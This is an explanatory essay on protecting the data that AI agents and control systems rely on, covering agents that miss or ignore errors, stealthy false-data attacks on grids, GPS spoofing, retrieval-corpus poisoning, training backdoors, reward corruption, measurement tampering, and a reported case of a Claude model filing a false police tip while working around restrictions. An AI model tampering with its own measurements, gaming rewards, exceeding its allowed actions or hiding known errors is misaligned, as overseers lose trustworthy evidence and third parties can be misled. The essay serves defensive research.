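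They argue that the models still registered the errors. Qwen3.5-9B gave the false words about the same probability whether or not it went on to correct them. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, since the same words would probably get similar probabilities in most contexts, whether they were true or false. Xu and colleagues provide clearer evidence. When they replaced a customer's payment identifier with a false one, the model's probabilities showed a mismatch in 30 of the 31 cases where the true one had appeared earlier. But the false identifier did not change the most likely next step in any of the 16 cases where the model had been at all undecided.

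Adding an instruction to check facts restored about a fifth of Qwen3.5-9B's lost corrections and had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues restored 58% of Qwen's lost corrections by adjusting its internal activations in a direction associated with correcting errors, but Qwen's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 78% to 61%.

A simpler remedy is to let the assistant report doubts even when its replies must be short. A shop, for example, can add a required field, visible only to staff, where the assistant notes anything that doesn't match. Reporting a doubt then becomes part of the task. Chen and colleagues did not test this. Where the operator can see the model's reasoning, a program could also search it for doubts that the answer leaves out.

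### Reporting an error and carrying on

Some agents state the problem and then ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. In 68 of them, or 72%, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs, an agent had received the evidence but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued as before. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

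When agents did respond to a problem, they usually tried again or changed the plan. None of these responses fully removed the mistaken belief that had caused the problem. The agent typically chose a different next step but kept the belief, so the problem came back in another form.

These figures are limited evidence about agents in general because the sample contains only failures, which excludes every run in which an agent acted on the evidence and succeeded. Also, most of the errors were the agents' own wrong decisions or inventions, and only one came from the outside environment. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the runs and did not have a person check its classifications. The study does show that having the evidence in the record is not enough to ensure that an agent corrects its mistake, which agrees with the AgentAbstain result that agents often carried on after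 receiving a warning sign.

A checkpoint outside the agent, like the one Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian designed, can block actions that rely on the disputed value. Once the dispute is settled, the agent also has to discard the wrong value and everything it concluded from it. Wang and colleagues estimate that going back to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it.

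### A test of current models

Most of these experiments used models that stronger ones have since replaced, and none of them measures all three failures on the same tasks. A test that did so would run several hundred tasks in four versions each:

- every tool result is correct;
- one value is wrong, and something the agent has already read contradicts it;
- one value is wrong, and one more lookup would reveal the error;
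- one value is wrong, and nothing available to the agent contradicts it.

The first version measures false alarms. The fourth version measures how often an agent flags a wrong value without evidence against it, so those flags should not count as detection.

The testers could copy the conversation when the wrong value arrives and ask the copy whether the value fits, to help distinguish a model that missed the error from one that noticed it and stayed silent. If the copy finds the error and the original doesn't report it, the model was able to detect it. The question is a hint, so the testers should also search the original's reasoning, where visible, for signs that it noticed the error. They would then check the log for later actions that relied on the wrong value, to see whether reporting an error changes what the model does. Half the tasks should include the usual office instructions to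 be brief and add no comments, because these made a big difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

With 400 separate tasks, the testers could measure a detection rate near 90% to within about 3 points. The acceptable detection rate depends on how often the data is wrong and how much harm a missed error would do. Suppose an agent flags 90% of wrong values and 1% of correct ones. If one tool result in 100 is wrong, the agent would flag 189 of 10,000 results, 90 of them correctly, and miss 10 errors. A shop could probably accept that, but a waterworks would still need a second gauge.

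## Accidental faults and deliberate manipulation

A second gauge protects a waterworks against a jammed float, because two floats rarely jam at the same level. It gives much less protection against a person who can change both readings. Most of the checks described so far detect inconsistent data, which accidents usually produce. An attacker who knows the check can choose false data that pass it.

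### False readings that pass a residual test

The control centre of a power grid estimates the state of the network from its meters, and it uses a residual test to find bad readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how false readings can pass this test. In the simplified model that engineers often use, the readings are

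*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *x* lists the true values that the control centre needs to estimate, *z* lists the meter readings, and *e* lists the meters' random errors. *H* is a table of numbers that gives the reading each meter should show for any *x*. The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*. If the residual is too large, at least one reading must be bad.

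Suppose an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any list of errors. The readings would change in exactly this way if the true values changed by *c*, so the best estimate moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which is the same as before. This holds for any *c*, so the error can be as large as the attacker likes.

The simplest case is a tank with two equally accurate gauges. The only unknown is the water level, and the best estimate of it is the average of the two readings. The table shows what happens when the water is at 240.

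| | Gauge A | Gauge B | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false data | 241 | 239 | 240 | +1 and −1 |
| Gauge A reads 40 too low | 201 | 239 | 220 | −19 and +19 |
| Both gauges read 40 too low | 201 | 199 | 200 | +1 and −1 |

An accident usually affects only one gauge, as in the second row, and the residuals reveal it. Accidental faults will make both gauges wrong by the same amount only if they share a cause, like the ice that jammed two sensors on the Airbus near Perpignan. Someone with access to both gauges can deliberately make them wrong by the same amount, as in the third row.

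The false data don't have to shift every meter equally. In the earlier pipe junction example, 106 litres a minute flowed in, 58 and 42 flowed out, and 6 were missing. If somebody adds 5 to both the inflow reading and the first outflow reading, 6 litres are still missing. Dán and Sandberg, in *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, explain that such readings correspond to a state the network could be in. The test detects only readings that are too far from any possible state.

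Having many meters does not prevent this. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, altering the readings from just 10 was usually enough for Liu and colleagues to shift one chosen value by a chosen amount. The other 1,112 meters did not provide enough information about that value to reveal the false readings.

Such an attack is still hard to carry out. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer paper with the same title, point out that the attacker needs the grid's current layout, which changes often and normally only the control centre has. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The simplified model also becomes less accurate in large grids, which may limit the damage, and an experienced operator may notice something odd. But the attacker doesn't need a perfect match, because the test tolerates ordinary meter errors. For example, shifting the two tank gauges by 38 and 40 would leave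 residuals of only 2.

### How many sensors to protect

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. According to Dán and Sandberg, the set has as many measurements as there are unknown values, chosen so that they determine all of those values by themselves. Any false shift in the estimate would then require a change in at least one protected reading, which the attacker cannot make.

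The tank has one unknown, so one protected gauge is enough. The junction has two unknown flows, so it needs two protected meters, such as the inflow meter and one of the outflow meters. This rule depends on which sensors an attacker may control, whereas the voting rules described earlier depend on how many.

Protection has to cover the whole path from the water to the control room, which means guarding the gauge as well as signing its readings. A guarded gauge can still jam, so a disagreement between it and an unguarded gauge does not prove an attack.

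Fully protecting a large grid is expensive because it has so many unknowns. When the budget is limited, Dán and Sandberg choose the meters whose protection most increases the number of other meters an attacker would have to alter. They also consider intruders who break into a substation's communications and change all its readings at once. Stopping such intruders requires every substation to be protected or next to a protected one, and even that is not always enough.

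### False satellite signals near Delhi

Aircraft have had the same problem with satellite navigation. In a written reply to Parliament on 1 December 2025, India's civil aviation minister confirmed that some flights had reported GPS spoofing near Delhi's main airport. Spoofing means transmitting false signals that a receiver mistakes for satellite signals. The affected flights were using satellite-based procedures to approach runway 10, and their crews switched to contingency procedures. Flights to the other runways were not affected because conventional navigation aids were working there.

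A second satellite receiver on the same aircraft gives little protection because both receivers pick up the same false signals, as in the third row of the tank table. Aviation receivers also run a residual test. They need four satellites to work out their position and the time, so with five or more they can check whether the signals are consistent. The test was designed to detect a faulty satellite, and it can't detect false signals that are all consistent with a single false position.

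Jamming, which drowns out the satellites' signals, is easier to notice because the receiver can no longer determine its position. Similarly, AI agents detect an error message much more easily than a plausible wrong value.

An aircraft's inertial system calculates position from the aircraft's own movements, so a false outside signal can't affect it directly. But its errors build up, so many aircraft correct it with satellite positions. A false satellite position can then spread into the inertial system, just as the gauge's drift spread into the tank model that operators reset every hour. The inertial system remains useful as a check only if it stops taking corrections when the two positions begin to diverge.

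Ground beacons are a better check because they use different transmitters. The minister said that India keeps a minimum network of them. Signatures also help. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered signed navigation messages since July 2025, but only receivers built to verify the signatures benefit. Replayed signals remain a risk, as they do with signed gauge readings.

### Planted documents

Language models that retrieve documents have a similar weakness, except that the attacker often needs no special access, because anyone can edit a wiki or publish a web page. In the best-known early demonstration, *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose questions and a false answer to each. They then added five texts supporting each false answer to a collection of about 2.7 million. The models of the time gave the false answer to 97% of the chosen questions.

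This was a severe test, since the system read only five texts per question and all five could be planted. But when it read fifty, the attack still succeeded on 41% of questions that require combining facts. It also worked when the model checked claims against documents, the use most relevant here. The model returned the attacker's chosen verdict on 97% of the claims, or 88% with another version of the attack.

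Ordinary quality checks would probably have missed the planted texts. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, and the planted texts changed at most 0.4% of the answers. Removing duplicates did not help, because each text was worded differently.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared four ways of using retrieved documents, with the same language model (GPT-5-mini) in each. He tested 921 questions for which the normal search results included a document with the right answer, and planted one document per question. One version of the planted document stated a wrong answer, as an outdated page might. The other was designed to rank highly in the search and to cast doubt on the correct sources by calling them outdated. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions that each design answered correctly without a planted document.

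| Design | Correct without planted text | Misled by plain wrong text | Misled by crafted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads ten passages together | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| An agent searches as often as it likes | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Ten models read one passage each, then debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| A model writes code to search and compare about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

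A buyer who tested these designs only with accidental errors would choose the searching agent. But the crafted text misled that agent almost twice as often as it misled the design that compares thousands of passages. Testing only with accidental errors can therefore lead a buyer to choose the wrong design for a system that has to withstand attacks.

Part of the difference between the two texts comes from the search. The plain text reached the first three designs for about 61% of the questions, while the crafted text nearly always reached them. The wording also mattered. When the plain text reached the agent, it misled the agent 14.9% of the time, about a third as often as the crafted text did.

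The debate design shows that giving each document to a separate model is not enough to protect against planted text. Nine of the ten models received no planted text, but they could read one another's arguments and change their answers. In the voting method described earlier, a planted page can affect only the vote based on that page. Korn's version of the debate also gave no definite answer to 41% of the questions even without an attack, possibly because it differed from the original design.

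Korn can't say how much of the last design's advantage came from its method rather than from the larger number of clean passages it read. The attacker also used the same text against all four designs. An attacker who knew which design was in use might do better, so 24.4% is not an upper limit.

### Ordinary errors in a document collection

Collections also deteriorate without an attacker. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured the effect of this deterioration with 700 multiple-choice questions and a collection of 182,546 documents. They wrote one correct document for each item in a larger question bank and had a language model produce twelve damaged versions of each. Some gave a false answer, some contradicted the correct one, some had mistyped numbers, and some replaced the content with filler on a related topic.

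They then controlled which documents the search could return. In the "mixed" column below, it could return any document, and about 79% of what it returned was damaged. In the last two columns, it could return only documents with that column's kind of damage, and the figures are averages over three levels of severity.

| Model | No documents | All correct | Mixed | False answers | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
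| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 74.7% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 82.4% | 52.2% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 50.4% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 29.9% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 74.7% | 27.2% | 94.0% |

The models scored almost the same with correct documents, so a test on a clean collection does not show how they handle errors. Knowing more did not make a model more resistant to false documents. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but much lower when the documents were false. Every model scored lower with false documents than with none.

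The mixed collection did far less harm, because the search often returned some correct documents too. By contrast, Korn's simplest design usually gave the wrong answer when only one of its ten passages was false. The comparison is rough, because the models and questions differ and many of the damaged documents in the mixed collection were harmless. Still, it suggests that the proportion of bad documents is a poor measure of the danger when someone has chosen their content and the question they target.

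Yang and colleagues' results are better for comparing kinds of damage than for predicting error rates in a real collection. One model wrote all the damaged versions, and it belongs to the same family as two of the models tested. Also, the documents on a subject in a real collection are rarely all false.

### What the defences cost

Several recent defences remove suspicious documents before the model reads them. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines two fast filters with an optional check by a language model. One filter groups the retrieved texts by meaning and keeps the largest group, and the other looks for a pattern typical of known attacks. On 100 general-knowledge questions, the two filters reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 3%.

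Then Bin Munir and colleagues reworded the planted texts to avoid the second filter. The attack succeeded 45% of the time with no defence and 32% with the two filters, so the filters had lost most of their effect. Adding the language model's check reduced the success rate to 15%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question, compared with about a third of a second for the filters.

The added check compares each document with what the model has already learned, so it can't help with facts that are new to the model. When Bin Munir and colleagues tried it on ten questions about recent events, it produced no judgement on any of them.

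*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another defence, which looks for words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur across several retrieved documents. At a balanced setting, it detected about 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on about 13% of ordinary questions. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, 10,000 questions would produce about 9 correct alarms and 1,300 false ones.

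Agreement among genuine documents can also set off this detector. When at least three genuine documents supported the same correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%, although that test had only 17 questions. A voting system counts agreement as support for an answer, and this detector counts it as a sign of possible manipulation, but agreement alone doesn't show whether the documents are independent. The detector also isn't designed to catch a single planted document, and Korn used only one.

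In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) filter out texts that contain an unusually dense mix of words from the question and the answer. A stricter threshold catches more planted texts but also discards more genuine ones. Such a filter could easily flag a shop's own list of frequently asked questions, because each entry repeats a question and answers it directly.

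### Planted text in training data

False documents can also reach a model during training. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) and added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training text. The documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in their input.

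A hundred planted documents did not reliably poison the models, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, adding more training data gives no protection. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

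A few hundred random mistakes among billions of sentences have little effect, because they don't all train the model to do the same thing. The planted documents, by contrast, all link one rare phrase to one behaviour, and almost nothing else in the training text contradicts them. A developer who tests the finished model with normal questions won't see that behaviour, because those questions don't contain the phrase.

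The experiment has important limits. The leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is a simple effect that is easy to notice. The researchers did not show that 250 documents could make a large model repeat a false fact or write unsafe code, or that the effect would survive the further training that companies do before releasing a model. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's data filters. Still, the result is a good reason for developers to look for small groups of unusual documents, even when the data set as a whole seems clean.

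### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Testing a check with random faults can show how well it handles accidents. If it detects all 300 random faults in a test, testers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such faults. But if each fault affects only one of two gauges, no number of trials will include an equal shift in both.

To find out whether a design withstands manipulation, somebody has to try to defeat that particular design. A useful test would meet four conditions:

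- The testers know how the design works, including its thresholds. Zou and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.
- They can alter only what a real attacker could reach, such as one gauge or five documents.
- They can change their approach after each failure, and they report how many attempts they made.
- They report the results for the most vulnerable questions as well as the average, and count false alarms on clean data.

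A low success rate offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each new version of a planted text had an independent 3% chance of success, 50 versions would give a 78% chance that at least one worked. A 3% success rate could instead mean that three questions in 100 are always vulnerable, in which case the attacker only needs to find one of them.

None of the document defences described here has passed such a test. Bin Munir and colleagues came closest, but their attacker knew only that the filters existed. They did not test an attacker who also knew the filters' settings or which model did the grouping, and they call this the most important gap in their evaluation.

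An adaptive test can prove that a design is unsafe, but passing it shows only that these testers failed to defeat the design. A mathematical guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought of, provided its assumptions hold. If one gauge on the tank is protected, for example, no false data can shift the estimate far without raising the alarm. The testers should then try to break that assumption, perhaps by checking whether a contractor with a key could reach the protected gauge.

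Some sources need less effort than this. If nobody gains from falsifying a shop's count of its own stock, tests based on past mistakes are probably enough. Product specifications are different, because a manufacturer may profit from a false one and can publish it where the shop's AI assistant will find it.

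## When the AI being checked can alter the data

Unlike an outsider, the AI being checked often already has the access it would need to falsify a gauge or a database, because its job is to act on the things the sensors measure or to update the records its supervisors read. It can also learn to falsify data without a motive. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the system's behaviour a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a behaviour raises the reward by making a measurement wrong, training makes that behaviour more common too.

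*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. This scored about 20% more than winning would have, although the boat lost every race.

Rare errors matter more when a system searches for high scores. If a gauge misreads at one water level in 1,000, an ordinary controller will seldom encounter the error, but a controller rewarded based on the gauge's reading may find that level and keep the water there.

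### True reward and observed reward

Everitt and colleagues separate the reward the designers intend from the reward the system receives. In each state of the world *s*, the true reward is *R*(*s*) and the observed reward is *R̂*(*s*), both between 0 and 1. A corruption function *C* connects them:

*R̂*(*s*) = *C*<sub>*s*</sub>(*R*(*s*)).

The subscript means that the corruption can differ from state to state. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum. So *C* turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged everywhere else. A robot that maximises its observed reward will stay in the shower.

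Taking more readings doesn't help. Random noise cancels out over many readings, but this sensor reports 1 every time the robot enters the shower.

### Worlds that look the same

The robot can't discover the fault from its rewards alone. Suppose it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.9 for baking cakes. The table shows two worlds that would both produce these readings.

| | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
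|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In world A the sensor is wrong in the shower, and in world B it is wrong in the kitchen. Each true reward in B is 1 minus the true reward in A. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns X over 100 steps in A, it earns 100 - X in B. For example, always baking earns 90 in A and 10 in B, while always showering earns 0 in A and 100 in B.

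Everitt and colleagues judge a robot by its regret, which is how much less it earns than a robot that knew which world it was in. A robot that always bakes has a regret of 0 in world A and 90 in world B, while one that always showers has a regret of 90 in A and 0 in B. Dividing its time equally between the two gives a robot a regret of 45 in either world, and no other plan has a lower worst-case regret.

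Their theorem generalises this by showing that if every true reward and every kind of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any plan is at least half that of the worst plan. This is because each world has a counterpart with identical observations and opposite true rewards. A designer therefore has to assume something about the corruption before any method can work.

An agent can still do badly even if at most *q* states are corrupt and the designers have made some states safe, such as a laboratory where they have checked the sensors. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward and doesn't try to maximise the reading itself. It still has to settle on the state that looks best given its evidence, and if that state is corrupt, nothing it observes will correct the mistake. They construct cases where this agent does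 almost as badly as possible, even though only two states are corrupt and there are many good states.

### Learning about a state from somewhere else

The solution is to let the AI learn about a state while it is in a different one. The short circuit affects only the readings the robot takes in the shower. If the robot goes to the kitchen and asks a person whether standing in the shower is useful, the answer doesn't pass through the broken sensor.

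Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent able to reach every state can learn all the true rewards if each state's reward meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe it from a safe state;
- the agent can observe it from more than 2*q* states, of which at most *q* are corrupt.

Under the second condition, the majority of the observations must be right, as with the water gauges.

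Their simplest example has two states, which could be two rooms. Each room has a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one room is corrupt, meaning the agent may receive false reports while it is there.

| | What the agent observes in room 1 | What it observes in room 2 | Possible true rewards (room 1, room 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each room reports only on itself | Room 1 gives 0 | Room 2 gives 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
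| Each room reports on both | Room 1 gives 0, room 2 gives 1 | Room 1 gives 0, room 2 gives 1 | (0, 1) |

In the first row, the true rewards could be 0 and 0 if room 2 is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if room 1 is. The agent can rule out only 1 and 0, which would require both rooms to be corrupt. In the second row, any answer other than 0 and 1 would mean that both rooms gave false reports, so 0 and 1 must be correct.

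Two observations of each reward are enough here only because they agree. The theorem requires more than 2*q* observations, in this case three, so that the agent can determine the reward even when some of them conflict.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails the condition because the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. This gives one observation per state, which is more than 2*q* only if *q* is zero. If a corrupt state reports a high reward, no other observation can contradict it. An agent can meet the condition if it sometimes receives a careful human evaluation in a safe laboratory, or if it learns from stories, since people can tell stories about any state anywhere. Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case, because the person's actions mostly give information about states close to the current one.

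The theorem assumes that the corruption stays fixed. The agent may enter a corrupt state, but it can't create new ones. If it can alter the laboratory's sensors or mislead the person in the kitchen, *q* isn't fixed and the guarantee no longer holds. Everitt and colleagues leave open the question of how to handle corruption that the agent can influence.

### Choosing at random among good options

Many systems have no second way to observe a reward. For these, Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward.

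Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt and at least 3.2% of states have a true reward of 0.968 or more. With the threshold at 0.968, the agent chooses at random among at least 32 states and has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one, so its expected true reward is at least about 0.94. An agent that always takes the highest reading could choose the corrupt state and earn nothing. In general, if *q* of *n* states are corrupt and good states are common enough at every threshold, the best threshold guarantees an expected true reward of at least (1 − √(*q*/*n*))².

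Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid where one corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Good tiles have a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps.

| Agent | One good tile | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random choice above 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Random choice above 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
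| Random choice above 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

The standard learner's observed reward was 0.92 in both cases, so anyone who saw only that number would have thought it was doing well. Random choice did much better with four good tiles, though its results varied widely between runs. With one good tile, the highest threshold was hardly better than the standard learner.

Quantilisation depends on fakes being rare among high-scoring options. If a task is nearly impossible but its result is easy to fake, most high-scoring plans will be fakes, and choosing among them at random won't help. The version for agents that can't stay in one good state also requires estimating the value of every fixed plan, which Everitt and colleagues describe as unsuitable for practical use.

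### Eliciting latent knowledge

Another approach is to ask the AI what really happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the research organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the problem of getting a truthful answer. In its example, an AI has learned to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and another program uses these predictions to search for actions whose results look good.

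ARC's standard illustration is a diamond in a guarded vault. The search may find a plan that stops a thief, or one that makes the cameras show a diamond whether or not it is there. The AI predicts the same pictures for both plans. But to predict them for the second plan, it may have to work out that somebody would interfere with the cameras. That information is latent, meaning it is inside the model but not in its output. The problem is how to train the model to report it.

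Developers could ask the model questions whose answers they know, and train it to answer correctly. But a model could pass this training either by reporting whether the diamond is in the vault or by answering with what it predicts a person watching the cameras would believe. These two methods give different answers only when the cameras have fooled the person, and the developers can't grade those answers because they have been fooled too.

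Hiding an extra camera is a partial solution. Developers could keep its recordings out of training and use them to catch a model that reports only what the known cameras show. This works until the AI infers the camera exists, perhaps from where people have put cameras before.

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited solutions from the public, called the problem unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy ARC's researchers had thought of, they could describe a model that would have the right information but still answer a simple question wrongly. ARC added that such models may or may not arise in practice, so the counterexamples show that none of these strategies is guaranteed to work, but not how often each would fail.

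ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking at why the model predicts a diamond on camera. Normally, the prediction depends on the diamond staying where it is and reflecting light into the camera. If a thief swaps it for a perfect copy between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation no longer applies. A detector would learn the usual explanation from cases where people are sure nobody interfered, and would flag predictions that arise in another way. ARC said it still lacked an adequate definition of an explanation, and that finding the explanation inside a large model might be impossible.

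### A benchmark for measurement tampering

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, turned a simpler version of the problem into an experiment. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four sets of examples, each with several imperfect measurements of one outcome:

- **Diamond in a vault.** Short programs add, remove or replace objects in a simulated vault. Three measurements check the greatest hardness, the greatest shine and the vault's printed description.
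- **Generated stories.** An AI in a story has to earn a certain profit, and an auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and examines the transactions. Sometimes the AI plans to deceive the auditor.
- **Text properties.** A language model rewrites a text according to a list of conditions, and the measurements look for signs that the last condition held. Other conditions can produce the same signs.
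- **Function correctness.** A short program passes or fails several tests. A wrong program may pass them all.

Each set has a trusted part, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, in which they may be wrong. The detector learns from the text and the measurements but never sees the true outcomes in the untrusted part. It must tell real successes from fake ones, in which every measurement looks good but the outcome is bad. Its score is the chance that it rates a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

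Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then looked for signs of tampering in its embeddings, the numbers it computes while reading an example. The table shows how three of the methods scored on the vault programs.

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Learns to tell examples whose measurements conflict from trusted ones, then looks for similar signs where all the measurements are good | 0.93 |
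| Dirtiness probing | Learns to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, and suspects those least like the trusted ones | 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Trains the model's overall verdict on everything except the untrusted successes, which might be fake | 0.89 |

A score of 0.93 still leaves many false alarms. If the ratings of real and fake successes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the fakes would also flag about a third of the real successes. With 100 fakes among 10,000 apparent successes, a reviewer would receive 95 fakes and about 3,300 real successes.

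The methods did less well elsewhere. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was still far from perfect, and some simple methods did worse than guessing. Probing also beat the simple methods on the text properties. On function correctness, no method clearly improved on the simplest ones, partly because the language models had trouble predicting the test results.

Even the vault result may depend partly on the artificial data. Roger and colleagues replaced the programming keywords and symbols with arbitrary letters, and the scores hardly changed. They took this as a hint that the detectors mostly rely on patterns unrelated to understanding the code. More encouragingly, the detectors did about as well on programs with types of action that were absent from their training data.

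### Why several measurements might help

Roger and colleagues give two reasons to expect tampering to be easier to detect than other things a model does not report. Both apply only when there is more than one measurement, or one rich measurement such as a video.

The first is that failed attempts leave evidence. If an AI tampers with only one of two cameras, the pictures contradict each other. With a single yes-or-no sensor, a failed attempt looks the same as an ordinary failure. A detector can learn what failed attempts look like inside the model, then search for the same signs in cases where every measurement looks good. In the text and function examples, measurements often conflict for reasons other than tampering, so they lack this kind of evidence, which may partly explain the weak results.

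The second reason is that real measurements agree because they have a common cause. Two cameras both show a diamond because the diamond is there. If both are wrong, something else must make them agree, and a detector might find this difference in how the model arrives at its predictions. The same group's *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* compares tampering detection with the general problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. According to the paper, tampering detection is more likely to succeed, but a solution to the general problem would be more valuable.

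Roger and colleagues call these arguments speculative. If an AI's attempts either succeed completely or leave no trace, there is nothing to learn from. Their examples were also fixed in advance, with no AI trying to get past the detector, so the scores don't show how the detector would perform against a system whose training rewarded evasion.

### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page was a police site for unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form to say it might have information.

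The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this kind of form submission with three other behaviours, including working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. It calls the real-world impact of the known cases minimal. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning the model worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given.

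This case is relevant because an agent with an ordinary web browser added a false entry to police records that other people rely on. If the spam filter had missed the tip, a detective or another AI could have treated it as evidence. However, nobody was using the records to check the model, and there is no sign that it was trying to influence its own evaluation. In other case studies from 2026, Anthropic describes agents acting against their users' instructions, including one that altered records.

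### Separating the AI from its evidence

The simplest safeguard is to deny the AI write access to the data used to check it. For example, a shop's AI assistant may read an order's delivery status, but only the courier's scanner may change it.

Removing the AI's permission to edit the data is only a first step, because the AI can also affect the data indirectly. It might ask a clerk to update the record, or call another program that has permission to do so. The designer has to trace every way the AI's actions can affect the data. The table gives some examples.

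| Evidence | Access to remove | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| An order's delivery status | The assistant's permission to edit it | The assistant can persuade a customer to confirm a delivery |
| Tests of a program | The coding agent's permission to edit the tests | The agent can write code that handles only the tested cases |
| A tank's gauge | The controller's permission to recalibrate it | The controller can direct water at the float and lift it |
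| A room's thermometer | The heating system's access to the stored readings | The system can blow warm air at the thermometer |
| Customer ratings | The assistant's choice of who receives a survey | The assistant can promise refunds that the shop won't pay |

The last column can't be empty for an AI that does anything useful. A heating system, for example, has to change the thermometer's reading by warming the room. The difficulty is allowing changes that result from the room's warmth while preventing all others. Restricting access to the sensor isn't enough, because the robot in the earlier example had no permission to alter its sensor but could still change the reading by walking into the shower.

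Additional measurements can narrow this gap. A second thermometer across the room would show the stream of warm air, and the tank's weight would show that the float was too high. The designer should choose measurements the AI can't all influence with the same action. Taking some of them at times and places the AI can't predict also helps.

Training can undo the separation between an AI system and the data used to check it, even if the system's permissions stay the same. Suppose a company audits its heating system with a second, hidden thermometer and retrains the system whenever it fails. After enough rounds, the company will end up with a system that passes the audit, whether it heats the whole room or only the areas around the two thermometers. The company should therefore keep at least one measurement that it doesn't use to train the system or to choose which version to use.

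### Trials with a sealed record of the truth

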